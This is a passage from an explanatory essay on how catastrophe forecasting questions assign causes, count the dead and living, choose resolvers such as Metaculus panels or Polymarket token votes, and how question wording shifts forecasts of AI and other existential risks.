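| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Shapley shares: war, disease, AI | 383, 383 and 233 million | 383, 333 and 283 million |

The NESS test is the only yes-or-no rule in the table that counts all three factors as causes in both versions. When any two factors are enough to cause the collapse, the war and the virus form a sufficient set, and the set would not be sufficient without either one. The same is true of the other two pairs.

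Rules that apply a causal test to a threshold can still give strange results near it. If war and disease would have killed 829 million people and the AI fault adds two million, AI passes the but-for test. If war alone would have killed 840 million, a disease fails the test even though it adds 700 million deaths. Shapley shares change more gradually. In the version where all three factors are needed, if the resolver raises the estimate for war and disease without AI from 820 million to 840 million, the but-for answer for AI changes from yes to no, while AI's Shapley share falls from about 127 million to 120 million.

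### Why cause probabilities need not add up

A forecaster who gives consistent answers to all these questions may still end up with cause probabilities that don't add up to the probability of a catastrophe. If each cause question can resolve yes only when a catastrophe occurs, and at most one occurs, then

sum of the cause probabilities = P(catastrophe) × average number of yes answers per catastrophe.

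Under the but-for test, the probabilities of the individual causes can add up to more or less than the probability of a catastrophe without any error in the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a catastrophe with a single clear cause, 2% to one in which all three factors are needed, and 1% to one in which any two are enough. The chance of a catastrophe is 7%, but the cause probabilities add up to 4 + 3 × 2 + 0 = 10%, because the second kind of catastrophe is counted once for each factor and the third kind is not counted at all. If the last two chances were 0.5% and 2.5%, the chance of a catastrophe would still be 7%, but the cause probabilities would add up to only 5.5%.

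The XPT superforecasters' medians for the five causes add up to about 8%, against 9.05% for a catastrophe from any cause. The gap is not a reliable estimate of the risk from everything else. Hadshar notes that the organisers asked for the total separately instead of deriving it from the causes. The two pathogen forecasts also came from a post-tournament survey that most but not all participants answered.

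Medians also need not add up, even if every forecaster's own numbers do. Take three forecasters and only two causes:

| Forecaster | Nuclear | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| B | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| C | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| **Median** | **2%** | **2%** | **6%** |

The medians for the causes add up to 4%, and the median total is 6%. With other numbers the gap can run the other way. Means do add up when the same people answer every question, so organisers who want to compare causes with a total could publish means as well. They could also publish each forecaster's own sum. (A few very high forecasts can distort a mean, which is a good reason to report medians in the first place.)

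The Ragnarök series gives each catastrophe a single label, so its conditional forecasts should add up to 100%. The Metaculus forecasts were 25% for AI, 23% for biotechnology, 22% for nuclear war, 20.6% for "other risks", 10% for climate change or geoengineering, 9% for natural pandemics and 2.5% for nanotechnology, which add up to about 112%. The figures come from different dates and different groups of forecasters, and only 33 people forecast the question on other risks. Some forecasters may also be treating "due to" as a label that two causes can share, in which case 112% would be about right if one catastrophe in eight had two causes.

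### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to let one catastrophe resolve several cause questions as "yes", as the XPT does. The criteria then need a clause for catastrophes with more causes than necessary. One based on the NESS test would work: "A factor counts as a cause if, alone or together with some of the others, it was enough to reach the threshold, and those others would not have been enough without it." This covers cases where any two factors would have been enough but no single one would, which a clause limited to individually sufficient causes would miss. The question writer could also require the factor to have added at least 100 million deaths to those caused by the others in the combination, to exclude a factor that added only the last few deaths needed to reach the threshold.

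Suppose three departments in the invented case each report how many lives they could have saved by removing only their own factor. They would correctly report 600, 700 and 500 million, but a government that added these figures up would count many of the same people two or three times.

A question writer who wants the causes to add up to 100% can require a single answer. The market *If AGI turns out to be a disaster, what will be the main cause?* resolves to the "primary cause" of a disaster involving artificial general intelligence, according to a consensus of authoritative sources. If no clear consensus emerges, the market is annulled (resolved as N/A). Historians have not reached a consensus on the influenza in a hundred years, so a catastrophe like the invented one would probably lead to annulment. Forecasters who expect this should concentrate on the disasters that would be easy to classify.

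A tie-break option, "several causes", could avoid the annulment. The question would resolve to it whenever no cause has more than half of the Shapley total, as in both versions of the invented case. However, this option would cover the catastrophes that many people fear most, and readers couldn't tell from a 30% forecast for it how much of that probability involves AI.

With fractional resolution, the AI question would instead resolve to 0.23 if all three factors were needed and 0.28 if any two were enough. It would resolve to 0 if no catastrophe occurred. Under the Brier score, a forecaster does best by reporting the expected fraction. Because the fractions for each catastrophe add up to 1, the forecasts for all causes should add up exactly to the chance of a catastrophe. But a forecast of 1% could then mean a 1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by itself or a 4% chance of a catastrophe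 for which AI is a quarter responsible, and an official might respond differently to each.

Fractions also require much more work from the resolver. With three factors, the but-for test needs three counterfactual death tolls and Shapley shares need six. With the seven causes in the Ragnarök series, the but-for test needs seven and Shapley shares need 126. Historians have struggled to estimate even one counterfactual death toll for 1918.

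The result also depends on how the writer lists the factors. Suppose the new virus had escaped from a laboratory, and the list included the virus and the escape separately, with both needed for the epidemic. In the version where all three original factors are needed, the disease's combined share would rise from 383 million to 483 million and AI's would fall from 233 million to 175 million, although the catastrophe itself would be the same. A writer who uses Shapley shares therefore has to fix the list of factors in the criteria and forbid the resolver from splitting them.

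The last remedy is to replace "What caused it?" with separate questions about the trigger, the mechanism of death and any aggravating factors. For the 1918 influenza pandemic, many historians could agree that a new virus was the trigger, pneumonia was the usual mechanism and the war was an aggravating factor, even if they disagreed about how many deaths to assign to the war. In the invented case, the triggers are the war and the virus, the mechanisms are violence, infection and hunger, and the AI fault is an aggravating factor.

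This would be especially useful for AI, because existing questions differ in how they treat a supporting role. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a survey of forecasts on Metaculus and the prediction-market site Manifold, describes a Manifold question that counts AI only if it was involved in the decisions that led to the disaster, so helping people develop a weapon is not enough. Another Manifold question also counts misuse and the use of AI in conflict. Two Metaculus questions exclude disasters caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. They might also exclude the invented case, since the fault kills people only when the staff stop correcting it.

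Separate questions do not produce a single headline probability of an "AI catastrophe", and the question about aggravation still depends on a counterfactual. Most question sets would probably do best to allow several yes answers and add one question of this kind: "If a catastrophe occurs, will faults in AI systems have increased the number of deaths by at least 250 million?" The answer is yes if all three factors were needed, because the AI fault added 500 million deaths, and no if any two were enough, because it added only 100 million to a disaster that was already happening.

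## Deciding who resolves the question after a disaster, and on what evidence

In the invented case, every death toll was given, but after a real disaster someone would have to estimate them. The estimates would start from the world's population before the disaster, which nobody knows to the nearest ten million.

### Counting the living

The UN builds its population estimates country by country. Its demographers start from a census, add births, subtract deaths, adjust for migration and move each age group forward a year at a time. For the 2024 edition they drew on 1,910 censuses going back to 1950 and 3,189 sample surveys, along with registers of births and deaths where countries keep good ones.

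Some of the censuses are very old. Lebanon last held one in 1932, Afghanistan in 1979 (incomplete), the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1984 and Nigeria in 2006. India's last was in 2011, and its next headcount is due in February 2027. This year's population figure for such a country is a projection from an old count, and projections become less accurate over time. Paraguay expected to find about 7.5 million people in its 2022 census and counted 6.1 million, nearly a fifth fewer, though there had been no disaster.

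National errors partly cancel out in the world total. The UN's 2022 edition projected 8,119 million people for mid-2024, and the 2024 edition raised that figure by 43 million, or 0.5%. The gap between the UN and US Census Bureau estimates is larger. The UN estimated that the world population reached eight billion on 15 November 2022, while the Bureau put the date at 26 September 2023, which implies a difference of about 60 million people, or 0.8%. A threshold of 10% of the world population is 830 million people, so errors of this size would matter only in a close case.

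A disaster would make the errors larger, but not all of them would do harm. The resolver of a net-decline question compares two counts, and if both miss 2% of the people, the percentage fall is still right. The danger is that the second count misses more because people have fled or are avoiding officials. Suppose the share missed rises from 2% to 5% while the population truly falls by 8%. The measured fall is then

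1 − (0.92 × 0.95) ÷ 0.98 ≈ 10.8%,

and the question wrongly resolves yes. A change of three percentage points is not extreme. South Africa's census missed an estimated 15% of people in 2011 and 31% in 2022. Statisticians there corrected the total with a follow-up survey, which a ruined country might not manage.

### Counting the dead: COVID-19

No global disaster has been measured better than COVID-19, yet estimates of its death toll still differ by millions. The table covers 2020 and 2021. IHME is the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle.

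| Measure | Published | Deaths, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed COVID-19 deaths | Daily | 5.4 |
| Excess deaths, IHME | March 2022 | 18.2 (17.1–19.6) |
| Excess deaths, World Health Organization | May 2022 | 14.9 (13.3–16.6) |
| Excess deaths, IHME again | 2024 | 15.9 (14.7–17.2) |

Counts of confirmed deaths were available quickly but missed nearly two-thirds of the deaths in the World Health Organization's total, mostly in countries with few tests or poor death registers. If the same share were missed in a future disaster and the criteria counted only confirmed deaths, about 2.3 billion people would have to die before the official count reached 830 million.

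Excess deaths are a better measure, but they depend on a model of how many people would have died anyway. The World Health Organization first estimated 195,000 excess deaths in Germany, which has excellent death registers, then cut the estimate to 122,000 after correcting its projection of normal mortality. It had no usable death figures for the period from more than 80 countries and had to predict them.

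Governments may also dispute the result. The World Health Organization estimated 4.7 million excess deaths in India, about ten times the official COVID-19 toll, and the Indian government rejected the method. India did not publish its count of registered deaths for 2021 until May 2025. The count was 10.2 million, about 2.1 million more than in 2020. That increase makes the official toll very hard to believe, but it doesn't confirm the 4.7 million estimate, because many deaths in India go unregistered.

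If a resolver's best estimate were exactly 830 million deaths, an uncertainty range proportionally as wide as the World Health Organization's would run from about 740 to 925 million, or 9% to 11% of humanity. Questions would be fairly safe to resolve when the estimate was clearly above or below 10%, as long as someone could still make an estimate of that quality.

### What survives a loss of 10%, 50% or 95%

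Larger losses need less precise statistics. Let *L* be the true loss as a share of the population and *e* the relative error in the count of survivors. If the earlier population is well known, the resolver misjudges the loss by

*e* × (1 − *L*).

If the count of survivors is off by up to 10%, a true loss of 10% of the population could be measured as anything from 1% to 19%. A loss of 50% would be measured as 45–55%, and a loss of 95% as 94.5–95.5%. The smallest catastrophe that counts therefore needs the best data, but it is also the one most likely to leave statisticians able to collect it.

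Official statisticians may not be free to publish what they find. The Soviet Union kept a working state throughout the Second World War, though it lost about 14% of its people. Stalin gave the toll as about 7 million in 1946, Khrushchev as 20 million in 1961, and Gorbachev as almost 27 million in 1990. In 1937, after a census exposed the population shortfall left by famine, Stalin suppressed the results and had the officials in charge arrested. A question that relied on the official source would have been resolved promptly but incorrectly both times.

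Cambodia shows that sparse data can be enough to resolve a question. The country held a census in 1962 and not again until 1998, and the Khmer Rouge ruled in between. In 2015 the demographer Patrick Heuveline estimated that their rule caused between 1.2 and 2.8 million excess deaths, or roughly 15–35% of the population. That range is very wide by ordinary standards. It is still enough to settle a question with a 10% threshold, but not one with a 25% threshold, which falls inside the range.

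Demographers from the rest of the world could study Cambodia afterwards, though. If half of humanity died, some national statistical offices might still function in the least damaged countries. Elsewhere, a resolver might have ration lists, phone records and, for as long as somebody ran the ground stations, satellite images. After a loss of 95%, a resolver would have scattered local counts at best. These would probably overstate survival, because nobody would be left to report from villages where everyone died. A question writer can at least preserve the starting figure by stating the pre-disaster population in the criteria.

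### Who applies the criteria

| Resolver | What has to survive | Weak point even in normal times |
|---|---|---|
| Named statistical source | The office and its data collection | The source can stop, change its method or lie |
| Platform staff | The company, its records and its website | Little time for each question |
| Expert panel | Experts, and someone to convene them | Members and voting rules are often unspecified |
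| Question's author | One person | May have forecast on the question |
| Token holders | The internet, a blockchain and a token worth owning | Large holders dominate |

A named source leaves the least room for argument as long as the source is available, but it may not be the final authority on a forecasting platform. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* treats a named source as a way to find the true answer, unless the question writer stresses that the forecast is about the source itself. If the source closes or becomes inadequate, Metaculus does its best to find a functional equivalent.

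Only the platform's administrators can resolve its public questions. They can close a question without an answer by marking it "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, or "annulled" if the facts are clear but the question's wording or assumptions failed. Neither is scored, so both are annulments in the sense used here. A question about a catastrophe with an unknown death toll would be ambiguous. If the toll were known but the but-for test gave two defensible answers, the question would presumably be annulled.

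Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* also exclude any question likely to need more than about 15 minutes of administrators' effort, unless it is important enough. The seven Ragnarök causes would take considerably longer to assess. For questions it considers potentially among its most important 1%, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council of one or more named people who decide the answer, and can replace a member who is unavailable.

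Resolving the question on Metaculus assumes that Metaculus will still exist in 2100. If an organisation has a 1% chance of closing each year, it has a 48% chance of lasting the 74 years until then. At 3% a year, the chance falls to about 10%. The Future of Humanity Institute, whose 2008 Oxford survey collected forecasts for 2100, closed in 2024.

The XPT's organisers chose a panel of experts for its nuclear question "if reasonable people disagree" about whether the event occurred. A panel can weigh conflicting evidence, which suits a nuclear winter much better than any single statistic does. But the fine print doesn't name the members, who would appoint them or how many must agree. It also doesn't specify who decides that the people disagreeing are reasonable. (The later project that required more than 80% of a panel to agree was clearer on the voting, at least.)

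A question's author knows what it was supposed to mean, but is an unreliable choice to resolve questions about distant events. In Mantic's *When will global population peak*, copied from the site Manifold, the answers run to "2071 or after", and the author promises to wait for official figures. The author counts a yearly fall of 0.1% as a peak, but the UN's and the Census Bureau's population figures differ by several times that much. Metaculus doesn't let authors resolve their own public questions.

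People can also appoint an arbiter after a dispute has arisen. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. Nobody had defined "restaurant" or "regularly", so the two sides eventually picked an arbiter. This worked because both were alive, in contact and willing to accept the verdict.

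AI models could help resolve the question. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) suggests that language models could read the criteria and check the evidence in routine cases, with humans deciding the ambiguous ones. A model could sift far more records than a panel could, but it would still need electricity and reliable records. It would also be awkward to use a model to decide whether AI had caused the catastrophe.

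### The pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank arranged $425 million of insurance against epidemics in poor countries, $320 million of it as bonds. Investors received high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met written conditions, so nobody had to judge whether it was "serious". AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling company, did the calculations, using the World Health Organization's outbreak reports as evidence.

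For a coronavirus, the main conditions were:

- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- at least 250 deaths for the riskier bonds to pay, and 2,500 for the safer ones
- at least 20 deaths in a second country
- a growing number of cases in the poorer countries that the scheme covered

COVID-19 passed 2,500 confirmed deaths in late February 2020, but the required 12 weeks did not end until late March. In early April, AIR Worldwide found that the growth condition was still unmet, although the pandemic had closed much of the world by then. Later that month, AIR found that all the conditions had been met, and the World Bank allocated about $196 million to 64 countries.

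An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed more than 2,200 people between 2018 and 2020, but the World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing because too few people died in a second country. The economist Olga Jonas, who had worked on pandemics at the Bank, argued in 2019 that the bonds' conditions delayed payment until it was too late to stop an outbreak. The Bank dropped its plans for a second issue.

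The contract worked well as a piece of question writing, since it produced an answer within weeks and investors accepted it. But its conditions suited its purpose badly, because waiting for deaths to accumulate protects investors against false alarms while delaying money that a health ministry needs earlier. The delay would matter less for a forecasting question, which doesn't have to pay for an emergency response. Relying on confirmed cases and deaths would be a bigger problem, because a country that stopped testing would appear to have a shrinking epidemic.

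### A "permanent" peace with Iran

Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares in possible outcomes, uses a looser mechanism. In June 2026 it had to decide whether the United States and Iran had agreed to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. By then, traders had exchanged more than $345 million on whether a deal would come by various deadlines, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). That figure is the total trading volume, not the amount at stake.

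Accrue's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?* reproduces the resolution rule. The agreement had to signal a lasting end to military hostilities, and "explicitly temporary" agreements did not count. Both countries had to sign it or formally adopt it in writing, or both governments had to confirm publicly and clearly that it was in place. The main source was official information from the two governments, but a consensus of credible reporting could also be used.

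The memorandum the two countries announced that weekend declared an "immediate and permanent" end to military operations and committed them to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. Supporters of a yes resolution pointed out that President Trump had called the deal "now complete" and that Iran's Supreme National Security Council had confirmed it, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). Opponents replied that a deal that leaves the nuclear programme for later is an interim one, and that Trump did not sign until 17 June, two days after the deadline.

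The case for a yes on the word "permanent" is stronger than the opponents allowed, because the rule required a lasting end to the fighting but didn't require the countries to settle everything else. It is less clear that the timing qualified. The rule didn't require a signature if both governments had clearly confirmed the deal, but it didn't specify whether a president's social media post counted as clear confirmation.

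Polymarket lets anyone propose an answer by posting a bond, typically of $750, and anyone else can dispute it within two hours. If a second proposal is also disputed, the question goes to a vote among holders of the cryptocurrency UMA. They debate for a day or two and then vote for about two more, and the whole process takes four to six days. Each person's vote counts in proportion to the tokens they commit. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the winners, which is supposed to reward honesty.

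The vote went to yes, with 565 people taking part, according to Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*. According to a losing bettor's analysis, the seven largest token holders had 50.3% of the votes and all chose yes, and at least three of the cryptocurrency wallets that voted yes had also bet on yes. Such conflicts of interest are not unusual. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that some token holders ruled on markets where they had money.

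The seven large holders may not have changed this result, though. While voting was still open, more than 99% of the voting power had gone to yes. If the final split was similar, about 98% of everyone else's votes were also for yes. The penalty for voting with the losing side is a bigger worry. A small holder who favoured no, but could predict that the large holders would vote yes, would lose tokens by voting honestly. The near-unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence about which answer was right.

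A catastrophe question would probably go to a vote, though few Polymarket questions do. Polymarket cites that rarity in defence of the process, and a spokeswoman quoted in Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* put the share at 0.2%, although the founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy". Holders would also have little reason to fear losing tokens if the disaster had made the tokens worthless.

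The losers of the Iran vote threatened to sue. In July, two other traders sued Polymarket over a different vote, on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale only after the deadline. According to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), the traders allege that Polymarket added a clarification that in effect required public confirmation by the deadline. The token holders then voted no.

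The Strategy dispute is about the difference between a deadline and an evidence date, which Polymarket questions have treated in opposite ways. PolymarketGuide's *All Precedents*, an independent guide, describes an earthquake question that allowed a week after the deadline for the event to appear in the official list. Executive order questions resolve no if the US government's official journal hasn't published the order by noon the next day, even if the president signed it in time. A catastrophe in December 2099 would resolve yes under the first approach and no under the second.

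### Clauses for a damaged world

A writer can prepare for some of this with a few extra sentences, each of which brings its own problems.

The criteria can name successor resolvers: "If Metaculus cannot resolve this question, the following institutions may do so, in this order." If each institution has a 1% chance of closing each year, a single institution has a 48% chance of surviving to 2100. With three institutions, the chance that at least one survives is 86% if their closures are independent. Their closures would not be independent in a global disaster, so it helps to choose institutions on different continents. An institution that hasn't agreed to the task may still refuse it, and even one that has agreed may interpret the criteria differently from the people who wrote them.

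A fallback order of sources might begin with the UN, then move to the US Census Bureau and finally to a panel's estimate from surviving records. askmagnus' *Resolution Criteria and Use of Reporting Sources* also allows archived copies if the original source disappears. The starting and final populations must come from the same source, because taking the first from the UN and the second from the Bureau would show a fall of about 0.8% even if the population had not changed. The clause must also define when a source has failed. If it covers only sources that have stopped publishing, Stalin's figure of 7 million would stand, but if it covers sources that the resolver considers unreliable, the resolver can discard any unwelcome figure.

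The standard of proof determines how close cases resolve. Suppose the threshold is 830 million deaths and the best estimate is 850 million, with a standard error of 50 million. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the true toll passed the threshold is about 66%. The question resolves yes if the standard is "more likely than not" and no if it is "at least 90% likely", since the higher standard would require an estimate of about 894 million. A high standard prevents false alarms, but it also makes any poorly documented catastrophe more likely to resolve no, and the worst catastrophes may be the most poorly documented. "More likely than not" is usually the better choice for a question meant to measure risk.

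A waiting period gives the evidence time to arrive. The single day in the lead Ragnarök question is too short, and the five and a half months in Tamay (2021), the version on "other risks", are probably too short as well. Metaculus can postpone both dates, but forecasters can't know by how long. Five years would have been enough for the main COVID-19 estimates and for India's registers, and waiting until 2105 for scores would matter little to most people who made forecasts in 2018. But witnesses die and records decay during a long wait, and the resolver may not last five years either. The criteria should therefore provide for someone to collect the evidence early, even if the decision comes late.

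It also helps to record the date of the event separately from the date of the resolver's ruling. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, had to date each event retrospectively by the first web report that met the rule, because the delay before resolution depended on the process.

With provisional resolution, the resolver announces a first answer after perhaps one year and a final one after five. Officials get an early answer to use, and later evidence can still correct it. Metaculus already re-resolves questions when it discovers an error, and some of its questions provide for a second resolution once final data arrive. Changing the answer works for scores, which a platform can recalculate, but it is much harder with money, because a market may be unable to recover what it has paid the winners. People may also keep quoting the provisional answer after the final one is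 announced.

The last clause sets a default for cases nobody can decide. 0xkowloon's *Market Resolution* lists four permitted answers in UMA's system: yes, no, unknown and too early. "Too early" is useful because it keeps the question open, but the question has to close eventually.

The choice of default changes the best forecast. The forecaster from the earlier example gives a catastrophe an 8% chance and expects half of all catastrophes to be too muddled to classify. Suppose also that, without a catastrophe, there is a 10% chance that the platform and its successors have closed.

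| If nobody can decide | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| The question is annulled | 4.6% |
| It resolves no | 4.0% |
| It resolves yes | 17.2% |

None of these is close to 8%. A default of yes counts an ordinary bankruptcy as a civilizational catastrophe, while the other two miss half of the catastrophes. If a panel still exists but can't reach the standard of proof, the question can resolve to the panel's probability, as in the XPT's question on laboratory escapes. With a well-calibrated panel, this would bring the best forecast back towards 8%. However, a panel under political pressure can choose 50% to avoid answering.

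If there is no panel either, "no" is probably the best default, because it is simple and keeps bankruptcies from counting as catastrophes, though someone must still survive to record it. Anyone who publishes the forecast should then state that it leaves out disasters nobody could document.

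## How much wording changes the forecast

The forecasters in the examples so far have read the fine print and already have a probability in mind, such as 8%. Many real people have no number in mind for a rare disaster until someone asks, and the form of the question can then change their answer enormously.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The most dramatic example comes from a survey that the XPT's organisers ran alongside the tournament. They recruited 912 college graduates online and asked them for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median answer was 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. The graduates' median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

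The organisers then went back to people from the same sample with a list of ten known probabilities, including the chance that a fair coin lands tails (1 in 2), that lightning kills a person (1 in 300,000), and that a random newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million). This time people filled in the X in "a 1 in X chance". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. An estimate of 5% is 750,000 times the first figure.

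The answer format and the list of examples changed at the same time, so the survey can't show which mattered more. A percentage scale may draw people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, while a list that includes lightning and presidents may draw them towards odds of one in millions. Answering a second time may also have changed the forecasts, since some people probably guessed that the organisers expected a different number. To separate the effect of the format from that of the examples, the organisers would need four randomly chosen groups, using percentages or "1 in X", each with and without the examples.

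Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that when the team removed the lowest probabilities from the list in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have had no idea how rare such events are, or they may have used the bottom of the list to mean "very unlikely", whatever the number was.

The lower answer isn't obviously better. Ord's table in *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets alone at about 1 in a million over the next hundred years. Someone who gives 1 in 15 million for extinction from every cause combined has to believe that Ord's figure is much too high. But 5% may not be a considered judgement either. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. She told a podcast that she was an optimist about AI, then put the chance that it would cause human extinction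 at about 15%.

Reference probabilities can raise a forecast as well as lower it, and can make it more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000.

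One such case proves little, and forecasts of human extinction can't be checked against a known frequency. The Forecasting Research Institute listed better ways to elicit low probabilities among five research topics in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. By 2024 the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment for the Institute, using events whose frequency is known. Karger said that some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate answers, but the team had only a few hundred people's forecasts and he didn't know whether the result would hold up. The team had not yet tried the list of examples on experts or superforecasters, who are more used to small probabilities and might change their answers less.

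### Three wordings in a survey of AI researchers

The best evidence on how the wording of a cause affects forecasts comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024). Each respondent answered one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

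| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question describes a narrower event than the first. If people lose control of advanced AI systems and humanity dies out as a result, then AI advances have caused the extinction. AI advances could also cause extinction in other ways, for example if a government deliberately used a working system to build weapons. The probability for the second question should therefore be no higher than for the first, yet the median answer was twice as high.

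The doubling exaggerates the effect, though. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. Across the three questions, that share ranged only from 41% to 51%. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points. Given the spread of answers, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the two wordings had the same effect. The 2022 edition, with about 150 people per question, also found medians of 5% and 10%.

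AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the group that runs the survey, instead emphasises that the wordings agree, since every version had a median of at least 5%. That is a fair reading if the aim is to show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it is less reassuring to an official who has to choose between 5% and 10%. The group surveyed researchers again in 2024, but in late 2025 it still described the results as coming soon.

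One explanation for the higher median is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than a broader event that includes it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had been active in student politics. When students compared two statements about her side by side, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

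Tversky and Kahneman also tested a version on people at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The second group's average answer was 0.47%, more than three times the first group's 0.14%. The invasion provides a reason for the break in relations, and a loss of control may similarly provide a reason for human extinction.

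Unlike the students, the AI researchers saw only one question each, so none of them contradicted themselves. A researcher who answered 10% about loss of control might have given 12% to the broader question. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups held different views, but they may have interpreted their questions differently. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction" can be misread as the probability of extinction if people can't control such systems, which could reasonably be higher than the answer to the broader question. Asking some researchers both questions, and having them explain each in their own words, would help show whether they had committed a fallacy or misread the sentence.

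The researchers' 5% could also mean something closer to one in a million. Grace and colleagues cite the XPT's public survey and accept that a similar effect might apply, although AI researchers have more training with numbers. They point out that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures, so examples of rare events might not lower those answers by much. That is reasonable for people who have thought hard about the risk, but respondents who had barely considered it also had a median of 5%, and their answers may be easier to change.

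### Listing the causes

Question writers often add examples to a headline for clarity, as in "a global catastrophe, for example a nuclear war, a pandemic or an AI failure". Adding examples, which psychologists call unpacking, can raise the forecast even though the event is the same.

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed that asking about the parts of an event separately can raise its total estimated probability. One group gave an average estimate of 58% for the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. Other people judged the components separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for all other natural causes. These add up to 73%, though they cover the same deaths.

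The theory in the paper's title is that people judge descriptions, not events. Each description *A* has some support *s*(*A*), meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of *A* as opposed to *B* is

*s*(*A*) ÷ [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)].

Splitting *A* into parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, so the parts together get at least as much support as the whole. Suppose "a global catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no global catastrophe" has 9, so a forecaster answers 10%. If the question instead lists war, disease, AI and other causes, with supports of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the total rises to 2 and the answer to 2/11, or about 18%. The question writer could lower the answer by listing ways the world might avoid a catastrophe.

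The effect depends on which examples the writer chooses. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking a category into unusual members, such as listing cirrhosis under "disease", could lower people's estimates. A catastrophe question that lists supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts as examples might therefore get lower forecasts than one with no examples.

The XPT superforecasters' estimates show no sign of the usual effect, in which the probabilities of separate causes add up to more than the probability of the whole. Their median forecasts for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear weapons and 0.01% from engineered pathogens, according to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's results. These add up to less than 0.5%, while the median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Medians need not add up, and the total covers other causes too, so this doesn't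 refute support theory. The superforecasters had months to compare their answers, unlike Tversky and Koehler's subjects, who saw either the whole or the parts.

### Changing the deadline

Over a longer period, a disaster has more chances to happen. If the chance is *p* in one period and the risk stays constant, the chance over *k* such periods is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

People often fail to adjust their forecasts for the length of the period in question. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, describes a study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers in which forecasters estimated the chance that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would fall. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% over three months and 41% over six, but at a constant risk, 40% over three months implies 64% over six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%, much closer to the 28% that a constant risk would imply.

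Members of the public in the XPT survey gave nuclear war a median 1% chance of causing extinction by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. A constant risk that produced 1% in the first eight years would produce about 3.5% by 2050 and 9% by 2100. They may have paid little attention to the dates, which is a simpler explanation than a belief that the danger was unusually high in the 2020s and would soon fade. The superforecasters' medians rose from 0.001% to 0.01% and then 0.074%, faster than a constant risk would imply.

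Adding "within the next 100 years" also did not change the median in the survey of AI researchers, and it lowered the mean by less than two points. This may be insensitivity again, but a researcher could reasonably think that AI will either destroy humanity within a century or never do so, in which case the deadline should not change the forecast.

A question writer can reduce the problem by asking each forecaster about several deadlines on the same page, as the XPT did with 2030, 2050 and 2100. They can then at least see when their numbers imply that nothing will happen for fifty years.

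### Metaculus and the XPT

Outside experiments, the effect of wording is mixed with the effects of other differences between forecasts. The forecast on Tamay's lead question was still 35% in mid-2026, while the XPT's median forecasts for a catastrophe by 2100 were 9% among superforecasters and 20% among experts. All three are about a loss of 10% of humanity within five years, and readers could easily mistake them for answers to the same question.

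| | Metaculus | XPT |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 35% | 9% (superforecasters), 20% (experts) |
| People | 413 volunteers | 169 selected experts and superforecasters |
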